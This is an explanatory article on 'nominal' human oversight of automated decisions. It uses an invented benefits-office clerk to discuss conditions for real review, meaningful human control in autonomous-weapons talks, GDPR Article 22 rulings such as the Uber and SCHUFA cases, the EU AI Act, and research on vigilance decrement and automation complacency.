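# Nominal human oversight: when people remain in charge of automated decisions only on paper

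## What separates real human oversight from a formality?

Human oversight is a person's power and duty to check, change or stop what an automated system proposes or does. Governments routinely require it when software is used in decisions about people. A judge may consult a risk score, for example, or a welfare office a fraud score, as long as a person makes the final decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies, more than half of them laws or bills. Green argued that all of them rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms, but most of the research suggests that people cannot do so reliably. When they cannot, the review usually continues anyway and becomes nominal oversight, which exists in the procedure or the record but has little or no effect on outcomes.

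In an invented but ordinary case, a benefits office runs software that gives every claim a fraud score. When a score passes a threshold, the software flags the claim, and a clerk sees the claim number, the score and two buttons. "Approve" confirms the flag and suspends the payment. "Refuse" opens a form in which the clerk must justify the refusal to a supervisor, who decides whether it stands. The clerk has ten seconds for each flag. The clerk came from the data-entry team, and nobody has explained what the software counts as a sign of fraud.

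If the office replaced the clerk with a timer that pressed "approve" on each suspension after ten seconds, and the same payments stopped on the same days, then the clerk had been adding nothing to the decisions. The office would still lose the name in the log and the ability to say that a person had suspended the payment.

Human oversight is substantive when the reviewer can notice errors and change the outcome, and does so for enough of the wrong recommendations to matter. Someone who reviews a nearly faultless system may agree with it almost every time and still provide real oversight, because they would have stopped a bad recommendation. The most familiar form of nominal oversight is rubber-stamping, which means approving recommendations without examining them. Oversight is also nominal when a reviewer studies every file carefully but their objections have no effect.

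*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also makes results part of its definition. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks, and its effectiveness as the drop in the likelihood and severity of harm. A person might achieve this by taking over when the system fails, by catching its errors or, most demandingly, by working with the system so that together they outperform either alone. The clerk's post is meant for catching errors. The paper also warns that a badly designed post creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

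### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers, lawyers and soldiers usually describe oversight by the person's position relative to a "loop". A person is in the loop if the system cannot act until they approve, on the loop if it acts by itself while they watch and can intervene, and out of the loop if it acts and nobody can intervene in time.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives an example of a car journey that contains all of these. The car waits for the driver to confirm a lane change, so for lane changes the driver is in the loop. It picks a new route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, which puts the driver on the loop. In an emergency it brakes before the driver could react, and for that moment the driver is out of the loop, although a driver who can set the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand still has some influence over the braking.

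Baum and Laux call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch. A process with a gate waits for someone's approval, while one with a switch runs until someone stops it. The two can look almost alike on a screen. "Suspend the payment if the clerk approves" and "suspend the payment in ten seconds unless the clerk objects" differ by a few words, but if the clerk doesn't respond, the payment continues under the first rule and is suspended under the second.

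These labels describe a person's position in the process, which does little to guarantee real oversight. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into the same three classes, but counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because supervision was so limited that the operator was effectively out of the loop. The clerk in the benefits office is in the loop, which on paper is the strongest position, but Baum and Laux deny that this makes the clerk an overseer. They reserve the word for someone who is prepared and able to monitor the process and step in, and they think a good switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. Their usage is stricter than the everyday one, though they accept that the same person can be both gate and overseer. The worry is that someone who is part of a process is badly placed to judge it.

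Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the "human in the loop" metaphor for decision systems. In an office, keeping someone "in the loop" means sending them information, normally without expecting them to act on it. In engineering, a control loop carries instructions back to the machine. Vendors who advertise a "human in the loop" benefit from the reassurance of the engineering sense, while often supplying something closer to the office one. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", modelled on greenwashing, meaning a claim of human involvement where the human has no evident effect.

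### Five conditions

A reviewer needs enough information, time, competence, authority and motive to review a decision properly, and the clerk has too little of each. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) gives nearly the same list and uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement.

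| Condition | What a reviewer needs | What the clerk has |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The evidence behind the recommendation, and some idea of where the system goes wrong | A claim number and a score |
| Time | Long enough to weigh that evidence | Ten seconds |
| Competence | The skill to judge the case without the machine | Experience of data entry |
| Authority | The power to make a different decision stick | The right to ask a supervisor for one |
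| Motive | A reason to look for errors, and no penalty for finding them | A form to fill in after each refusal and none after an approval |

Improving the condition in one row does not necessarily help. A reviewer who sees only a score can do little more with it in ten minutes than in ten seconds. The refusal form also requires grounds, and because the screen supplies none, the reviewer can't use the authority that the "refuse" button seems to give.

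Authority and motive are not enough for effective oversight, as the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how the staff controlled the reactor and had every reason to save it, but took actions that uncovered its core. The instruments showed an open valve as closed, and no gauge showed whether water covered the core. The staff also had no training for that kind of emergency.

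Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a shorter list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, based on what a person needs in order to avert a risk. The person must have an available action that can avert it (causal power), know that the risk exists and which action would help (epistemic access), be able to choose that action and carry it through (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). They define an overseer as effective if and only if all four conditions hold to the degree the setting requires. They deliberately leave that degree open, because overseeing a factory robot requires different powers from overseeing a university admissions tool.

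Authority corresponds to causal power and motive to fitting intentions, while information, time and competence mostly contribute to epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues considered making competence a separate condition but left it out, reasoning that a competent person is one who knows what to do and can do it, which the other conditions already cover. They treat time pressure as an outside factor that undermines the conditions. A few seconds are too short to understand a warning, and a person who has only a split second to use the override also loses causal power. There is still a practical case for listing time and competence separately, because an inspector can ask an office how many cases each reviewer handles and what training they had, but epistemic access is much harder to inspect.

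Self-control doesn't correspond neatly to any of the five. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's attention would wander. That person could have the information, the authority and good intentions and still miss an emergency. Psychologists have studied this lapse in people who monitor reliable machines.

Motive is the condition that an organisation can most easily undermine by accident. Sterz and colleagues note that having to explain a decision can make reviewers more attentive, but that reviewers who must file a report after every override may let a bad output through when they can't think of a good explanation. The clerk's office has this arrangement, in which only overrides require a report. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of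 oversight jobs, acknowledges that designers may not be able to stop a person with conflicting interests from doing the job badly. It suggests that motivating, satisfying work may make suitable intentions more likely.

Sterz and colleagues judge oversight by the capacities of the overseer, while Gaube and colleagues judge it by the harm it prevents. These standards can give different results, because an able and willing reviewer may prevent almost no harm if the system's errors leave no trace that a person could see, and a lucky reviewer may prevent a good deal without understanding the system. The definition of substantive oversight given earlier requires both a person who could catch the error and a record of errors caught, so it is harder to satisfy than either standard alone.

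The capacities matter for blame too. According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make a person morally responsible, and without them the person is not. The clerk, then, isn't morally responsible for a wrongly suspended payment, even if the clerk's name is in the log. People in that position seem to sense this. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and its crash. These are reports of feelings, so they don't establish that the participants knew less, but they do suggest that taking away a reviewer's choice also weakens the reviewer's sense of knowledge and causal involvement.

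Even a reviewer who meets all five conditions is exposed to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation, or the absence of an alert, over other evidence. The reviewer may act on wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. The clerk can make only the first error. Claims that the software wrongly passed never reach the clerk's screen, so even a diligent clerk could not catch them.

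### Three routes to nominal review

Offices can end up with a clerk like this in quite different ways. In some, the review could never have worked. The office buys the scoring software, a lawyer points out that the rules require a person, and a developer adds a button for one to click. Green's survey suggests that legislators invite this when they demand a human decision without requiring evidence that a person can make one. Crootof and colleagues warn that a person carelessly added to an automated process will probably be powerless or ineffective, and may introduce new errors. The European Union's AI Act also calls for overseers to monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop a system. Schwemer and Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), think that this presumes almost superhuman capacities and that oversight may become an "empty shell" in practice.

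Other reviews work at first and decay as volume grows. Suppose the clerk once handled thirty flags in a seven-hour day, which left fourteen minutes to open each file and perhaps telephone the claimant. If the office then extends the software to every benefit it pays and flags rise to 2,520 a day, the clerk has ten seconds for each, though nobody has decided to abolish the review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest form, and the one that turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high.

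Reviewers can lose attention and skill as well as time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue among users of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks and repeatedly ask for permission. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper also gathers studies in which long use of automation wears down the skills a reviewer needs. It is a position paper, and some of its evidence on agents comes from users' own accounts, but the skill loss is an old finding in human-factors research. If the clerk has lost skills this way, restoring the fourteen minutes would not be enough to restore real review.

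An office can also keep the reviewer but take away the reviewer's powers. Perhaps the clerk used to be able to clear a flag outright, until managers who disliked the number of cleared flags sent every refusal to a supervisor. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that disregards the person's actions by default. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive. The clerk's "refuse" button is a real but unattractive option if the supervisor reads the forms, and a pseudo-option if the supervisor sends every one of them back.

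An approval log contains the same entries whether the review is real or a formality: a claim number, a score, a user name, a time and the word "approved". Kasneci and Kasneci make this point about approval in general. If reviewers pass most outputs unchanged, the model may be strong or the review may be ceremonial, so a recorded review is weak evidence that the organisation could have stopped anything. Timestamps help a little, because nobody reads a file in ten seconds, but they show only that the review is a formality now, not how it became one. To learn that, an outsider would need to know what the screen displayed on the first day, how many flags each clerk has handled since, and what happened to the refusals. The answers determine what could be done, since extra staff may restore a review weakened by volume but won't help if the button never had any effect.

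## What makes human control meaningful, and how do courts and regulators test for it?

Judges, regulators and arms negotiators often have to decide from the outside whether a person controlled an automated decision or only signed off on it. Most of them ask whether the person's involvement was "meaningful". The word became a standard through a campaign about weapons and now also appears in data protection law.

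### Where the phrase comes from

In 2013 the British government was promising that its weapons would always stay under human control. Article 36, a British campaign group, asked it to define that control and proposed a standard of "meaningful human control" over each individual attack. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 paper for the group by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, explains why the word "meaningful" is needed. Almost everyone objects to a machine that applies force with no human control, but someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, with no grasp of the situation, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense.

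Article 36 went on to list the requirements for control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the weapon, its purpose and where it will operate, and should be able to judge and intervene in time. Someone must also be accountable for the result. These requirements overlap with the five conditions for a real review, but they place more emphasis on the technology, because even a well-trained commander cannot control a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict.

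### Tracking and tracing

The campaigners' phrase did not define control, which left that task to philosophers. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) addressed the worry that autonomous weapons would create a "responsibility gap", meaning harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. They drew two conditions for meaningful control from a theory in the free will debate, which holds that people control an action if it responds to their reasons and comes from a process they can accept as their own.

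The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires every outcome to be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must be able to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

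Suppose a claimant at the invented benefits office receives compensation for an accident, and her savings jump. The benefit rules ignore this compensation, and she reported it by letter. The office has a reason to suspend people who hide money, but she has hidden none. If the software reacts to any sudden rise in savings and cannot register where the money came from, it will flag her just as it would a fraudster. The software alone therefore fails to track the office's reasons. The office as a whole could still track them if the clerk saw her letter and cleared the flag, but the clerk's screen does not show the letter.

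The clerk understands neither the software nor its error rate, and so does not meet the tracing condition. The vendor's developer understands the model but may believe that the office uses it to pick files for a closer look. The manager who set the threshold knows that payments stop, but has never asked how many flags are wrong. Each understands part of what is necessary, but the condition requires at least one person to understand enough. If the manager had tested the software on old cases, learned that one flag in five was wrong and chosen the threshold anyway, the condition would be met, and the manager would be to blame.

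The manager could therefore satisfy the tracing condition even if a timer had replaced the clerk. Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, and having a person do so doesn't guarantee that either is met. A system can also meet one condition and fail the other, as when a well-informed manager is fully answerable for software that ignores where a claimant's money came from.

Critics object that neither condition is easy to measure. To check tracking, an inspector would first have to settle whose reasons count, because the finance ministry, the caseworkers and the legislature may want different things from the same system. The inspector could then run test cases, but only for reasons they had thought of. Understanding comes in degrees, and an organisation could claim to meet the tracing condition by sending a manager on a course. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful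 Human Control*, tried to resolve an ambiguity in the idea so that designers could put it into practice. The objection does not refute the two conditions as an account of what control is, but it helps explain why soldiers and lawmakers have preferred rules about things an official can look up, such as a training record or a power to override.

### Judgement or control over weapons

The United States avoids the word "control". Its Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The January 2023 edition requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, describes "appropriate" as a deliberately flexible term, with no single level for every weapon or situation. According to the Service, the judgement concerns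 how, when, where and why forces use a weapon, and doesn't require anyone to control the weapon by hand.

A drone might circle over an area until its software recognises an enemy radar, then dive on it. A commander who chose the area, the hour and the type of target has exercised judgement in the American sense, even though nobody looked at the particular radar before the strike. It is much less clear whether the commander controlled the "individual attack", as Article 36 demanded.

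The directive does pair its loose phrase with firmer procedures. Senior officials must review certain kinds of autonomous weapon before development starts and again before forces receive them. Designers must also ensure that a weapon finishes its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else breaks off or requests further operator input. These rules limit what the machine may do unattended but don't set a minimum for what the person has to know or consider.

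In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the wording has moved back and forth between "judgement" and "control". The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that bans or restricts arms regarded as indiscriminate or excessively harmful. A group of governmental experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on elements of a possible instrument. Before the March 2025 session, Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025) noted that states had no mandate to negotiate a legal instrument, but welcomed the draft as a chance for them to converge on rules.

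The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) analyses the report's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, which covers weapons and other components that together can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The scope of this definition depends largely on what counts as an intervention. An earlier draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), stated that a weapon could still be autonomous when an operator had set the parameters of its targets. According to an automatic United Nations transcript from the final day, the chair explained that a weapon still meets the adopted definition if personnel name only a class of targets and leave the system to choose within it. The chair distinguished this from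 a case in which personnel had themselves identified a particular enemy formation.

According to EJIL: Talk!, the report's definition no longer requires that the parts be "functionally integrated", only that they operate together. This is a weakness because, in a network, one sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire, in a combination that changes from one strike to the next. If nobody can say beforehand which components make up the weapon, it is also hard to say what its operator is supposed to control.

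The drafts described the human role as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". ThePrint reported in March 2026 that this phrase was meant to make autonomous systems comply with the law of armed conflict. It combined the American term "appropriate" with the campaigners' term "control", and it was ambiguous from the start. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the chair asking delegations whether it sometimes allowed indirect control, exercised before the system selects a target.

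The draft that went into the last session included four specific measures on how people should exercise judgement and control over autonomous weapons, and it required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to keep both the measures and the requirement. The ICRC considered the rules on testing, predictability and reliability essential to making human control meaningful.

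The adopted text leaves out most of Article 36's second request, which concerned the technology. It affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The organisation blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, reported that Washington had sought flexibility on human judgement. Part of the request survives, because the chair later said the report's measures against risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

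Several governments also stated for the record that they thought the remaining words required little. Türkiye told the final session that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. A week later, Russia took a similar position in a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It called human control important for compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide the forms and methods. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Given these readings, the UN phrase sets a more demanding standard than the American one mainly because it includes the word "control".

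The states then met in Geneva for the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to keep working for two more years. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations rejected the verb "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

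Most states wanted more. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 in favour of negotiations by September, 70 of them voting members of the convention. But the convention works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement, as the Associated Press explains in Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The UN's disarmament chief said the path to a binding instrument was still open, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. For now there is no treaty definition of meaningful human control, and the standard for each army is whatever its government has adopted.

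### Article 22 and the token gesture

Data protection law has gone further, because people affected by automated decisions can challenge those decisions before a regulator or a court. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their own view and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

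Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It doesn't apply if a person takes a meaningful part in the decision, so organisations have an incentive to involve someone, even if only nominally. The European data protection authorities addressed this in their 2018 *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and someone who routinely applies automated results without actually influencing them does not count. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

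The clerk fails this test because they do not see the relevant data and cannot change a decision without the supervisor. The supervisor can change it but sees only the flags that the clerk refuses. Since nobody with authority examines the suspensions that the clerk approves, all of those would probably count as solely automated in law. The office could still make them if legislation allowed it and gave the claimants safeguards, but it could no longer claim that a person had decided.

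The guidelines do not bind courts, and a company's account of its own procedures can sound convincing. This was the difficulty in a case against Uber, which had closed the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspected fraud and that specialists in its risk team then investigated and decided. In March 2021 the District Court of Amsterdam accepted this and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

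The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding in April 2023, concluding that Uber had not shown that human involvement was much more than symbolic. No one at Uber had talked to the drivers in person about the accusations before closing their accounts, and Uber had not explained its reviewers' qualifications and knowledge. The effects were serious because the drivers lost their income from the platform.

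The appeal judges asked what Uber could demonstrate, and merely describing a review procedure was not enough. They did not need to time the reviewers or count their reversals. The judgment establishes that an organisation relying on a human reviewer should be ready to prove what the reviewer contributed. That is narrower than a finding that Uber's staff never looked at the evidence, which the judgment doesn't prove, but it is more useful to claimants.

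### Who makes the decision when everyone follows the score?

In the Uber case, one company both ran the software and employed the reviewers. Often the software and the person belong to different organisations, and each can then say that the other decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores the probability that people will repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It gave her the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

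The EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument that only the bank makes a decision in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank made a decision, the customer could ask the bank for an explanation it did not have, while SCHUFA, which calculated the score and had the explanation, would not have to give it to her.

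The Court didn't hold that bank employees were rubber-stamping, and it gave no figure for how strongly a lender must rely on a score. It also ruled on contracts, so applying the judgment to welfare payments would extend it. Still, under the judgment, a company can't avoid Article 22 just by sending its score to someone else who could, in theory, ignore it.

This ties the test more closely to results than the 2018 guidelines do, but lenders may follow a score closely because it is good or because their staff never check it. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether the staff would catch a bad score, though it may not matter much under SCHUFA, since in both cases the score does most to determine what happens to the applicant.

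### The British version

The United Kingdom put meaningful human involvement into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

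The new articles make the test explicit, but less now depends on it, because organisations may take significant automated decisions on most ordinary data if they inform the person and allow them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The stricter limits remain mainly for sensitive information such as health data. An organisation in Britain therefore gains less by pretending that a person decided. Article 22D also lets a minister specify by regulation that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A government could use that power to rule out token review, or to approve a form of review that a court would not have considered meaningful.

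In its existing guidance on AI and data protection, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, asks reviewers to weigh up and interpret a recommendation rather than apply it routinely. They should look at all the available input data, take other factors into account and have the authority and competence to go against the system. The ICO issued its 2026 guidance on the new articles as a draft for consultation, which carries less weight than a final text, and even final guidance does not bind a court.

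### Designing for oversight in the AI Act

Article 22 and its British successor matter once somebody asks who took a decision. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, starts earlier, with the people who build the system. It sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits, so the office's software would probably qualify. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

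As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable an overseer to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may exempt police, migration and border authorities from this requirement where it finds it disproportionate.

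Article 14 of the EU AI Act also addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The design must help overseers "remain aware" of this possible tendency, particularly when a system gives people recommendations for their decisions. Laws that rely on human oversight rarely acknowledge this problem. But a provider can add a warning to a clerk's screen without giving the clerk more time to review each case. Overseers who know about the bias may still defer to the system, and Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors they should catch.

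Nobody has yet tested these duties in practice. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices. Until then, Article 22 remains the main test that a person in the EU can use against a token reviewer.

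### What each test looks at

The standards examine different things, and a review that satisfies one of them may fail another.

| Test | Information | Time | Authority | Evidence of changed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and tracing | At least one person in the chain understands the system and its effects | Not specified | Someone in the chain can answer for the result | Asks whether the system responds to human reasons, without a measure |
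| Directive 3000.09 | Left to the "appropriate" level of judgement | Limits how long a weapon may act, not how briefly a person may think | Senior review of certain weapons before development and fielding | Testing of the weapon, not of the operator's interventions |
| 2018 guidelines on Article 22 GDPR | All the relevant data | Not specified | Power and competence to change the decision | Actual influence on the result |
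| Uber judgment | Reviewers' knowledge, and whether anyone heard the driver | Not decisive | Not decisive | Proof that the review was more than symbolic |
| SCHUFA judgment | Not decisive | Not decisive | A lender's formal freedom to ignore the score is not enough | How strongly decisions follow the score |
| Article 22A UK GDPR | How far the decision rests on profiling | Not specified | Part of the ICO's guidance, not of the article | Not specified |
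| Article 14 AI Act | The system's capacities, limits and output | A means of stopping the system, but no minimum for each case | Ability to disregard, override or reverse | None required |

Authority is the easiest condition to check on paper, because an inspector can read a job description or look for an override button. Time is the most neglected condition. None of these standards sets a minimum review time per case, although a court could treat a ten-second review as evidence that nobody had considered the data.

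The column on outcomes shows a larger gap. The SCHUFA test depends on how closely decisions follow a score, and the 2018 guidelines call for actual influence, but neither measures how many of the machine's mistakes the reviewer corrects. An organisation could satisfy most of these tests by giving its reviewers full files, training and the power to refuse, even if they still let through nearly every error that reached them.

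## Why do people who monitor reliable machines stop catching errors?

Even a well-equipped reviewer is likely to miss errors when the machine rarely makes any. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1940s in people who watch radar screens, X-ray images and aircraft instruments. They have found several causes, and fixing one often does not fix the others.

### Rare signals

During the Second World War, British airmen spent hours at a time searching radar screens for submarines and missed some that the radar had picked up. The psychologist Norman Mackworth imitated their task with a "clock test", which he published in 1948. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a plain dial in small, regular steps and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. The pointer made twelve double jumps in each half hour of a two-hour session. The volunteers missed about 16% of them in the first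 half hour and between 26% and 28% in each later one.

Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and they still dispute its cause. *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) reports that many researchers believe constant watching drains mental resources faster than people can restore them. Others suspect that people learn how seldom the task needs their attention and turn their attention to something else. Mackworth found that shorter spells of watching, breaks and feedback all helped.

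In the clock test, the signal vanishes in a moment. A baggage screener's image or a clerk's file stays on the screen until the person moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, so a brief lapse should matter less. But people doing this kind of work can miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without long hours. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

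People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Training does not remove it, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers. The effect gets worse as targets become rarer. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyzed millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport scanning, in which players were very poor at finding the rarest items.

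Haste is only part of the explanation. People who rarely find anything answer "nothing there" more quickly, and *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reported that misses fell when searchers could correct their answers. But slowing people down has not solved the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed remedies, including a forced delay before each answer and an eye tracker that showed searchers which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at. If reviewers of files behave like these searchers, a minimum time per case would not by itself restore their attention to rare errors.

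Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. Their 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and one ordinary display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed in extra displays with a known T and pointed it out after each answer, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, students improved most on the kind the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed that the students' eyes went more readily to items that looked like the planted ones, but that they did not inspect more items.

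Airports already use a version of this method, in which software projects a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards. An office could similarly plant wrong recommendations in a reviewer's queue. The students' results suggest that this would help mainly with errors like the planted ones, and an office can only plant the kinds of error it already knows about.

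### Trust in a machine that usually works

The volunteers in these experiments had to find the signals themselves. A person who supervises an automated detector has another reason to pay less attention, because the machine is already checking for signals. Psychologists call the resulting decline in monitoring "complacency".

In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with faults on the engine gauges. They had to step in whenever the system missed a fault. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when its reliability varied. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges did not become complacent.

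Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed such studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that people become complacent when other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Complacency affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. They explained both problems largely through attention. A complacent operator looks elsewhere, while a biased one may look at the contrary evidence and still give it too little weight.

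Complacency can result from a sensible choice rather than a moral failing. Someone with three tasks, one of which a machine does reliably, would be foolish to spend equal time on each. But this choice can leave nobody watching the machine. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a known way to prevent this by handing the task back to the operator from time to time.

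### Bainbridge's ironies

Handing a task back to people also preserves their skill at it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why that skill matters more as machines improve. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers tended to see operators as unreliable and automated as much of their work as possible. The operators were left with the tasks that designers did not know how to automate, and they also had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

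Taking over from a machine requires practice, which operators no longer get once the work is automated. An experienced operator who has spent years watching may have lost the skill. Operators usually have to step in because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. They also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who must take control within seconds cannot prepare this way.

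She thought classroom teaching was a poor substitute because people retain this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. She feared that the first generation of monitors were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors would not have.

Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that nobody can keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Monitoring therefore requires an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An approval log in a benefits office has the same weakness.

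Bainbridge's deepest objection was that a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions, which she called an impossible task. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

"Impossible" is too strong. Mackworth's volunteers still caught almost three-quarters of the double jumps in their last half hour, and a reviewer who knows something the machine does not can correct it without being better at its job. The clerk in the invented benefits office could have cleared the claimant who received the compensation payment just by reading her letter. Bainbridge's objection applies most strongly when the person and the computer work from the same data.

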